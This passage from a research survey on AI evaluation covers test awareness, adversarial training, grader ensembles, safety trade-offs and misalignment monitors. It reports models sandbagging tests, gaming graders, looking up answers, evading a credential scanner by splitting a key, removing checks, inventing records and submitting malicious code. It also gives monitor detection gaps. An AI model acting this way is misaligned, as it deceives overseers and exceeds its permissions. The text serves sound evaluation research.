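These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the result, because some cases that make the purpose obvious may also be easy. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised success substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it.

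Telling an agent that a test measures respect for warnings comes close to telling it to respect them, so the effect of naming the test's aim is less surprising than it sounds. The result shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change behaviour, but an explicit statement may have a stronger effect than the model's own guess.

Merely mentioning the evaluation had no effect, which makes it less likely that recognition alone lowers success but doesn't rule it out. The models already wrote that they were in a test in more than half of the cases, so the statement could tell them something new only in the rest. If recognition alone accounted for the whole gap of 37.4 points, recognising a test would have to lower success by at least 37.4/0.791, or about 47 points, because the model concerned mentioned the test at most 79.1 points more often in test cases than in real ones (83.7 − 4.6). If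 such a model already recognised 80% of test cases, telling it about the test in all of them would lower its score by only about 9 more points, which a small experiment could miss.

Wrong guesses probably don't explain everything either. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the correct guess, overall success would have risen by 15.2 points, from 46.1% to 61.3%. That would close the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. However, the overall figures combine the six models, and Hsu and Arnesen report that the largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong aim. Wrong guesses may therefore explain more of the gap in those models.

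Some of the gap could also arise because test designers tend to choose difficult situations, while many warnings in everyday programming are easy to follow. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

#### What the scores were still good for

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. Test scores can therefore give a developer some information about which model is more careful, even when the percentages are wrong. Small differences in score are a less reliable guide, because the gap between test and real-use results varied from 10.2 to 37.4 points. Two models with equal test scores could differ by as much as 27 points in real use.

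The same uncertainty affects tests of dangerous abilities, where a model that recognises the test might underperform on purpose. The o3 model sometimes did this in the question-answering task, where a high score would have blocked its deployment. An evaluator can't assume that awareness of the test caused a low score, but the model may be more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than its score indicates.

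No single correction can therefore convert a test score into a rate of behaviour in real use. An evaluator has to know how often the model recognises the test and what behaviour it infers the test rewards. One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models identify simulations of real use as tests about as often as they do production traffic.

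### Training models to behave the same either way

The Opus 4.5 post proposes making recognition harmless instead of preventing it. A developer would train a model on openly hypothetical scenarios, then use *consistency training* to make it behave the same way in realistic versions of them. If this worked, G and H would be equal, and the test score would be accurate however often the model recognised a test.

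One commenter argued that if training rewards a model for responding as though it never saw a hint about the test, the model has to leave something it knows out of its reasoning. The commenter worried that this could teach it to leave out other facts about its situation too, and suggested rewarding only the final action. The model would then be free to write about the test as long as it acted the same way with and without the hint.

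Another commenter doubted that even this would work. A model might come to recognise every training scene as a test, including the realistic ones. It would then behave identically in both versions, and the training would have nothing to correct. The model could still behave differently in real use, because it had never mistaken a training scene for real use.

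## Training for several tests or attacks at once

If tuning on one channel can worsen results on another, a developer may train on both. The developer then has to choose what counts as a good overall result, because the model with the best average may have a serious weakness on one channel.

### Average, worst-case and constrained objectives

Let L1, L2, ..., Ln be a model's error rates on n channels. A developer can combine them in several ways:

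- *Average*: minimise (L1 + L2 + ... + Ln)/n.
- *Worst case*: minimise the largest of the error rates.
- *Constrained*: minimise L1 while keeping each of the others below a set limit.

Each of these objectives can favour a different model, as in this invented example:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 30% | 13.3% | 30% |
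| Model B | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Model C | 8% | 20% | 20% | 16% | 20% |

Model A has the lowest average error, and model B has the lowest maximum error. A developer who wants the fewest errors on channel 1 and accepts error rates of up to 20% on the others would choose model C.

The worst-case objective can also apply to each case separately. A model then gets credit for a case only if it is right on every channel, and the share of such cases is its *union accuracy*. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of three channels. If it fails on the same 20% of cases on all three channels, its union accuracy is 80%. If the failures never overlap, it fails on at least one channel in 60% of cases, so its union accuracy is 40%. If the failures are independent, its union accuracy is 0.8³, or 51.2%. With ten channels at 95% each, union accuracy could be as low as 50%. The separate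 channel scores give only a range for union accuracy, so an evaluator needs the results for each case to calculate it.

### Three explanations for a trade-off

Suppose one model does well on channel 1 and another on channel 2, but a model trained on both does worse on each. There are three possible reasons:

- *Unavoidable conflict.* No model of any size could do well on both channels.
- *Too little capacity or data.* A larger model, or one trained on more or better examples, could do well on both.
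- *A training failure.* The model is large enough and the data sufficient, but the training method didn't find the right parameters.

Developers can test for a training failure by changing only the training method, and for a shortage of capacity or data by adding more. If none of these changes helps, the conflict may still be avoidable, because proving otherwise requires an argument that covers every possible model.

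### A conflict that no classifier can escape

The clearest results come from older research on image classifiers. An attacker slightly alters a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and the developer responds with *adversarial training*, which means training on pictures altered this way. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, but each only slightly. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change, so it can change a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which falls between the two.

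*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes a simple task in which a model that resists one attack is vulnerable to another. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with high probability. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on η times the label, where η is small.

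With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all the weak features averages 200 for inputs labelled +1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack that can change each feature by 2η = 0.04 moves the average sum from 200 to −200, while hardly affecting the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a total change of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum by only 2. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist the ℓ∞ attack and on the weak features to resist the ℓ1 attack, so resisting one leaves it vulnerable to the other.

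Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error rate of at least 1/2 across these two attacks, no better than one that always answers +1. The ℓ∞ attack can shift the weak features of inputs labelled +1 towards −1, and the ℓ1 attack can flip the strong feature of inputs labelled −1. The two groups then have the same distribution, so any classifier answers +1 equally often in both. If it answers +1 70% of the time, it is wrong on 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. The two error rates always add up to 1, and the same holds with the labels swapped.

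This conflict is unavoidable, but only for this task and for attacks at least this strong. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data is much more complicated. They prove that such a conflict can exist, but measuring its extent in real images requires experiments.

### What happened with real pictures

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks trained against a single attack resisted it well, but a network trained against all three attacks got only about half of the digits right when the attacker could choose which attack to use.

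Part of the cause was a training failure called *gradient masking*. The attacks used in training choose how to change an image by calculating the gradient, which shows how small changes to each pixel would affect the network's error. The network had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. Slightly brightening a black pixel then had no effect, so the gradient was zero and gave the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks no information about which pixels to change, even though a large change to a few pixels would have fooled the network. Attacks that didn't use gradients found those changes. A developer who tested the network only with the training attacks would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

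On CIFAR-10, a network trained against only ℓ∞ attacks withstood them on 71.0% of pictures, and one trained against only ℓ1 attacks withstood them on 66.2%. If there were no trade-off, a single network could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%, meaning it would withstand both attacks on that share of pictures. The best jointly trained network reached 61.1%. It classified all of its training pictures correctly, so it had enough capacity to fit both attacks, and more data might have closed the gap. But a large network can memorise its training pictures even when the two goals unavoidably conflict, so this result doesn't rule out such a conflict.

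Another CIFAR-10 experiment, which paired the ℓ∞ attack with small rotations and shifts, gives clearer evidence of a training failure. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves black pixels at its edges. A system could detect these and pass the picture to whichever specialised network suits it. Judging by the specialists' scores, such a system would average about 77% accuracy, but the best jointly trained network averaged only 73.0%.

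Union accuracy can overstate robustness if attackers combine methods. When Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's budget between a rotation and ℓ∞ noise on the same picture, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

#### A better worst-case step

Tramèr and Boneh's worst-case training ran each attack separately from start to finish, then trained on the altered picture with the highest loss. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one, which repeats these steps:

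1. Starting from the current version of the picture, take one step of each kind of attack.
2. If a result exceeds that attack's limit, move it back to the nearest picture within the limit.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and start the next round from there.

They compared this method with two simpler ones on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
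| Separate attacks, train on the worst | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Separate attacks, train on all | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Merged attack | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

All three used the same network design and the same pictures, so much of the earlier shortfall came from the training method. A network trained only against the ℓ∞ attack withstood it on 50.7% of pictures, and the merged method came within four points of that. The simpler methods were also hard to tune. On MNIST, training on the worst of the separate attacks exceeded 40% union accuracy in only 10% of the configurations tried, while the merged attack exceeded 50% in around 40% of them.

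The merged attack's advantage disappeared in later results. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) lists scores for a similar network, with slightly different attack limits and another set of test attacks. The merged attack scored 43.9% and the separate worst-case method 44.0%. The original 12-point gap probably arose because the older method was badly tuned. This still supports the explanation of a training failure, but gives less reason to credit the merged attack itself.

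#### RAMP and attacks left out of training

RAMP is based on the observation that a network trained against one attack quickly loses that protection when a developer trains it against another. It adds a penalty to worst-case training for differences between the network's predictions under the two attacks, on pictures that the network labels correctly under one of them. It also calculates the update that ordinary training on unaltered pictures would make, and mixes in part of that update for each layer where ordinary and worst-case training would change the weights in similar directions.

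For a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP's union accuracy was 44.6%, close to the 44.0% of plain worst-case training. RAMP had a larger advantage when fine-tuning large networks that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks, reaching 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, compared with 51.6% and 23.4% for the previous fine-tuning method. On ImageNet, accuracy under the ℓ1 attack rose from 23.8% to 30.0%, but accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and on unaltered images each fell by 2.4 points. A developer aiming for the best worst-case accuracy would accept this trade-off, but one with a strict limit on errors on unaltered images might not.

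More data seems to help by making networks better at resisting each attack, rather than by easing a conflict between attacks. With RAMP, a medium-sized network reached a union accuracy of 43.3%, and a wider one pre-trained on extra data reached 52.9%. The lowest accuracy under any single attack rose by nearly the same amount, from 46.5% to 55.9%. A much larger network, also with extra data, added only 0.4 points to the union accuracy.

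Jiang and Singh also tested six attacks that none of the networks had trained against, including simulated fog and snow:

| Training | Average accuracy on unseen attacks | Union accuracy on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 only | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| ℓ2 only | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| ℓ∞ only | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Separate attacks, train on the worst | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 50.9% | 26.1% |

Training against several attacks also improved accuracy on new ones, and it improved union accuracy more than average accuracy. But about three-quarters of the pictures still failed under at least one new attack. Another network, designed to handle blurred and noisy pictures, averaged 42.7% accuracy on the same attacks, but its union accuracy was zero because one attack caused it to misclassify every picture.

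Progress since then has been gradual. *S2O* (2026) adds a term to RAMP's training and claims the highest union accuracy so far at two settings of the attack limits. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several specialised networks and a router that controls how they are used for each picture. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of 10, its union accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for the merged attack of Maini and colleagues. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was 39.7% compared with 35.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures and under each separate attack also rose, so some of the older methods' losses were avoidable. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) measures union accuracy over a dozen kinds of attack, a much harder standard than the usual three.

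### Ensembles of graders

Developers of language models can apply the same objectives to learned graders by training several, called an *ensemble*, and combining their scores. The graders are all meant to measure the same quality, so their requirements don't conflict, as those of two attacks may. Developers hope a flaw in one grader won't appear in the others.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k graders' scores R1, ..., Rk for an answer:

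- Mean: (R1 + ... + Rk)/k
- Worst case: the lowest of R1, ..., Rk
- Variance-penalised: mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Suppose five graders score three answers, with λ = 0.5. Answer B exploits a flaw in one grader, and answer C exploits a flaw that all five share.

| | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (good) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
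| Answer B (bad) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Answer C (bad) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean prefers B to A, while the other two methods correctly prefer A. All three prefer C to both.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' experimental design, using a large grader in place of people. They trained five smaller graders on the same data with different random seeds, and in some experiments made 25% of the training labels wrong. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no overoptimisation, but mean scoring did when some labels were wrong.

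In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) on the KL divergence from the original model prevented the rest. With a single grader, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, and the model then gained noticeably less from training.

#### Errors that every grader shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They pre-trained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into a grader five times, which gave 25 graders for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pre-training seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

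All 25 graders had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the answers that one of them had picked as best. Graders from the same pre-trained model disagreed less, so they were worse at catching each other's mistakes. In one summarisation test, a larger grader rated the selected summaries above the original model's 85.3% of the time when a single grader had chosen them, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning had, and 90% when the members differed in pre-training.

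Even in the more varied ensembles, the graders shared some errors, like those behind answer C. When the researchers trained a chat model for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. The graders all gave higher scores to these features, so disagreement between graders did not reveal the errors. This is the case of positively correlated errors in the two-score model.

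Overoptimisation also appeared smaller when the final judge had been trained on the same preference data as the ensemble than when it was a language model that had never seen those data. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues' results looked better, since their large final grader had also labelled the smaller graders' training data.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later attempts to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need, for example by giving the members a shared network with separate final layers. But Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence suggests that graders that share more of their network are likely to share more of their errors.

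### Training for helpfulness and safety together

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) points out that training on a single combined reward fixes one balance between the two. A developer who wants a different balance has to change the reward weights and retrain.

Constrained training states the balance as a limit instead. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats helpfulness as the main objective and safety as a constraint. A common way to enforce such a constraint, used by the Safe RLHF method, is to maximise

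helpfulness − μ × (harm − limit)

and to raise μ whenever harm exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1. One version of a model has helpfulness 0.8 and harm 0.3, and a more cautious version has helpfulness 0.3 and harm 0. With μ = 1 they score 0.6 and 0.4, so training favours the harmful version. Because that version breaks the limit, μ rises. At μ = 3 the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and training favours the cautious one.

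Other methods look for updates that improve every objective at once. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) adjusts the updates for helpfulness and harmlessness in this way and reports strong results on both. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its method converges to a *Pareto stationary* point, where some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero and no small change to the parameters improves all the objectives. A quite different set of parameters might still do better on every objective, so reaching such a point doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable.

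#### A measured trade-off

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, measured the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness by training a Llama 3 model on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured harmlessness as the share of harmless responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness as the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

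| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both in sequence | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Both together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training for one goal clearly hurt the other. But the model trained for both together scored higher on both measures than the safety-only model, so the safety-only model had lost more helpfulness than safety required. The last two rows used 16 newly sampled answers per prompt, which may account for part of the improvement. Sampling 64 answers instead raised helpfulness from 39.6% to 46.4% for the model trained in sequence, and made no difference for the model trained for both together.

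Huang and colleagues trace the remaining conflict to the training prompts. If a prompt asks only for something dangerous, the safe answers are mostly refusals, and more than 30% of the responses to such prompts received the lowest helpfulness score. Sampling more answers doesn't help if the prompt allows no answer that is both safe and helpful. They therefore had a language model merge dangerous prompts with ordinary requests. A prompt about making an explosive might also ask how laboratories store unstable chemicals, so that an answer could help with that part and decline the other. They kept prompts on which the model being trained sometimes met all the goals and sometimes failed, and taught it to prefer its best successful answer to its worst failure.

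With a different set of helpfulness data, simply mixing the two kinds of prompt gave 56.2% harmlessness and 71.1% helpfulness, while using the merged prompts gave 96.5% harmlessness and 79.1% helpfulness. Separately, the researchers added up to 5,000 merged prompts to a fixed set of safety data. Helpfulness rose steadily to about 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%.

This is good evidence that better data can remove much of the conflict, but it is unclear how much of the second gain came from merging. Adding 5,000 ordinary prompts to another copy would show this. AdvBench and AlpacaEval are not designed to detect over-refusal, so it could have gone unnoticed. The evaluation also relied largely on other models as judges, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the graders used in training.

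Huang and colleagues go too far when they attribute the conflict entirely to prompts with a single purpose. Some requests have no answer that is good for everyone who might send them. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask, in the same words, which dose of a drug is lethal. As with the two groups of inputs in Tramèr and Boneh's proof, a model that receives only those words has to treat both people alike, however large or well trained it is. More information about the user, such as a verified hospital account, could let it treat them differently.

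## Designing tests that resist narrow tuning

Developers who train a model on several tests at once still need a test outside that set to check the result. The simplest way to get one is to write questions the model can't have seen.

### Hidden, new and rewritten questions

The questions and answers in a private test set are kept off the internet, so they can't end up in training data by accident. But outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and OpenAI's audits showed that a public coding benchmark can contain many. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because an evaluator who sends private questions to a model on the developer's servers gives the developer a copy.

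Keeping questions private does not fix a weak grader. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a version of CVE-Bench that combines some of the benchmark's public tasks with private ones. In each task, a model must exploit a particular software flaw to cause some effect on a server. Several models found loopholes in the grading. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that trapped the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data, the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

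Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. But each new model needs a new batch of questions, and evaluators have to show that each batch is as hard as the last. CAISI notes that an agent with internet access can look up answers during the test even when the benchmark is newer than the model. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI's reviewers caught GPT-5 three times and o3 once using solutions posted online. Cutting off the internet would prevent this, but some tasks need it. CAISI had allowed access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software, and o3 twice used that access to read a later version of the code it was meant to fix.

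Rewriting old questions with a program or a language model takes less effort than writing new ones. Yu and colleagues recommend methods that repeatedly turn a starting prompt into more complex variants. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 33 search for new forms of known risks, while 170 test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers.

Variants of a test expose a model that has memorised particular wording, but they all share whatever the generator leaves unchanged. If every variant of a password honeypot keeps the same convenient email, a model can still learn to recognise that email. A developer with the generator can also produce as much practice material as it likes.

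### Audit items

Schools face the same problem when teachers drill pupils for a test. In 2010 the education researchers Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed placing *audit items* beside a test's familiar questions. Audit items cover the same material but avoid the features that teachers have learned to drill. If pupils gain much more on the familiar questions, the difference estimates how far coaching has inflated their scores:

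inflation = (F₁ − F₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

Suppose tuning raises a model's score on familiar items from 60% to 80% and its score on audit items from 55% to 65%. The gains are 20 and 10 points, so the estimated inflation is the difference between them, 10 points. Comparing gains instead of final scores removes the 5-point gap from before tuning, which may only mean that the audit items were harder.

An evaluator could use both a new test written to match the original, such as GSM1k, and audit items in another format, which can detect format learning that the matched test misses. A lower score on the matched test than on the original would suggest that the model had memorised questions, and a further drop on the reformatted items would suggest that it had practised the format.

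The estimate requires many questions. With 400 familiar items and 100 audit items, the 95% margin in this example is about plus or minus 15 points if the two rounds of testing are treated as independent, so an estimate of 10 points would be inconclusive. With 1,000 audit items, the margin shrinks to about 7.5 points. A low gain can also reflect a real weakness if the new format requires an extra skill, such as reading a diagram. Audit items also become less useful over time, because a developer who learns which ones they are can tune the system to them too.

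### Tests from outside the developer

Developers have a harder time tuning a model to a test that someone else wrote and kept private. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, with both companies relaxing some of their external safety filters. Each company's tests were close to held-out tests for the other's models. But companies working on the same problems may build similar tests that miss similar failures. The advantage also shrinks after the first exchange, since each company then knows more about what the other looks for.

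In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more permanent arrangement. Independent auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company had selected, and would protect those measures from gaming. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. Letting findings lapse makes sense because, in the monitoring experiments, further training changed how well the same monitor worked.

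One drawback is that auditors would need confidential information about models and training. Another is that a company that chooses and pays its auditor could shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to prevent this and call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors. They give reasons for the design but don't measure how much it would reduce score inflation.

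### Leaving known failures out on purpose

Developers often test a monitor on the kinds of misconduct it was trained to detect, which shows little about how it will handle a new kind. Outsiders can't easily run a better test on commercial monitors, because these were trained on so much safety data that outsiders can rarely be sure a kind of misconduct is new to them.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors. Their paper, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, presents MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that includes a training set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of this set and put them in separate test sets. They then had a language model search samples of the training data for those failures. The model usually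 flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes.

The basic monitor is a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. The researchers also tried adding two detectors of unfamiliar text. The first uses a language model trained on the safe conversations and measures how improbable that model rates each word. The second compares the classifier's activations with those on safe training conversations, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

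D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations for the new conversation, μ is the average activations over the safe conversations, and Σ describes how the activations vary together. With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations between x and μ. With many activations, a deviation increases D more if it is in a direction where the training conversations varied little.

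The combined score is the classifier's score plus λ times the unfamiliarity score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of the familiar unsafe conversations, so the left-out failures had no influence on it. They set every threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations resembling the training data. With monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, the shares of unsafe conversations caught were:

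| Type of unsafe conversation | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

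A developer who tested the classifier only on familiar failures would have expected it to catch nine in ten. The paper reports average detection rates of 38.8% for the classifier alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but these averages include the familiar conversations. The averages for just the seven left-out kinds, calculated from the paper's table, are 31.3% and 39.2%.

The detectors add about eight points on the left-out failures but barely help with deception about tools or with insecure code. One reason is that a lie about a tool may involve only a few unusual words, which have little effect on an average over a long conversation. Larger classifiers also do better, but adding detectors helps more than increasing size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matches or beats a classifier about 20 times larger.

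The detectors also flag harmless text if it is unfamiliar. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier flagged none of them, while the combined monitor flagged 97.8%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the activation detector's data cut its false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing average detection. But this fixes only one kind of unfamiliar harmless text. Somebody has to notice each kind before fixing it, and a busy service may receive many kinds at once.

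Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would be enough. They trained a classifier on the original data plus six of the seven left-out kinds of failure, then tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six classifiers that had each learned one extra kind, counting a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Learning all six kinds together was much better for detecting hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most of the others.

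MOOD tests a method of building monitors, and its results don't give the detection rate of any monitor now in use. Researchers had already thought of the seven kinds of failure it includes. A developer who compares ten detectors on these test sets and keeps the best has started tuning to them. To check the choice, the developer would need to test that detector on an eighth kind of failure that was left out of the comparison.

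### Tests that resemble real use

A test of unfamiliar failures is still misleading if the model recognises it as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make its test scenarios more realistic. The institute tested whether models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. It used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. These results were often suspiciously convenient or obviously fake, so the researchers built a version of Petri that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

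To check how closely the tests imitated real use, they took records of AISI's own use of Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them through the test software. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models did slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers had written the sabotage scenarios themselves, and the models could still identify them as tests from the task, even though the surrounding software had become realistic. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for some risks, because companies probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work.

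The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, though they caution that a model might hold back unless it was confident of escaping detection. The method also has a selection effect, because the evaluating model can rewind the conversation and try another approach when the tested model mentions a test. The final version may therefore be one in which the tested model noticed nothing, or one in which the evaluator missed signs that it had noticed. The researchers expect selection for missed signs to be minor with current models.

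#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI builds tests from real conversations with identifying details removed. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a candidate model continues a conversation that began with an earlier model. For tasks that use tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, using a copy of the project's files and a record of the original session. Mistakes in these responses can reveal the simulation, so the method doesn't eliminate evaluation awareness.

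Outside evaluators rarely have such data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether these evaluators could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote new final answers to about 100,000 of the conversations. A judge model checked the answers for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in recent ChatGPT use.

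For three of the newer models, the WildChat rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average. That is imprecise for any single rate, but the real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the test could still tell common failures from rare ones. It could easily miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 100,000 is (1 − p)^100,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003% and rises as p falls.

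Predictions were far worse for six kinds of failure linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misreporting what the model had finished, with an average error about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so a developer of programming agents would learn little from it. Because the collection is public, developers can also train on its prompts.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. During one AISI test with live internet access, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI shut down every test run within an hour of the alert and stopped all related evaluations. A simulated internet would have prevented the harm but given models more signs that they were in a test.

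### Tests written from incidents

Some failures appear only when people start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that existing tests had not revealed. In one case, after a security scanner blocked it from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the whole credential was never visible to the scanner.

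OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is direct evidence that gains on a tuned test can carry over to real work, but OpenAI gives no figures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, added a monitor that reads whole sessions, and gave users more control. Without a version of the model that had only some of these changes, nobody can tell how much the training on incident tests contributed.

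OpenAI tested the new monitoring separately by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In the first weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around them. However, the replays covered only a small set of known situations, and a few weeks of limited use may be too short for a rare failure to appear.

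When a developer trains a model on a test built from an incident, the model can become narrowly tuned to that test. For example, it might learn never to split a credential but still get past the scanner another way, perhaps by asking a second program to fetch the file. The developer could write several tests from each incident and keep some out of training, but those tests would still come from incidents the model had trained on. Keeping an entire incident out of training would be a stricter check on whether the model had learned to respect restrictions in general.

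### OpenAI's three kinds of measurement

OpenAI's account of 3 December 2026 describes combining three methods because each misses things another may find. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* gives more detail on some limits, including those of the auditing agents.

| Method | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing models on known failures | Unknown failures, and changes in behaviour when a model recognises a test |
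| Observation in training and use | Finding failures on real tasks | Rare failures, misconduct that monitors overlook, and what a model would have done if a safeguard had not stopped it |
| Auditing agents | Provoking failures that are rare or too dangerous to wait for | How often the failures occur in real use, and anything beyond the agents' methods, access and resources |

An *auditing agent* is a model that searches for ways to make another model misbehave. It can change the task, watch the response and adapt its next attempt. OpenAI says its agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in its fixed tests, the company confirms the finding and writes a new test.

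The three methods overlap more than the table shows. Fixed tests built from audits miss what the auditors missed. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks warnings of misconduct and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run, so it is also tuning against the monitors that produce those warnings. Comparing results on fixed tests with behavior in real use is a partial check, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two directly.

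Auditing agents can themselves learn to score well without doing the job. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings looked, or for correctly identifying a behaviour they had planted in another model. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

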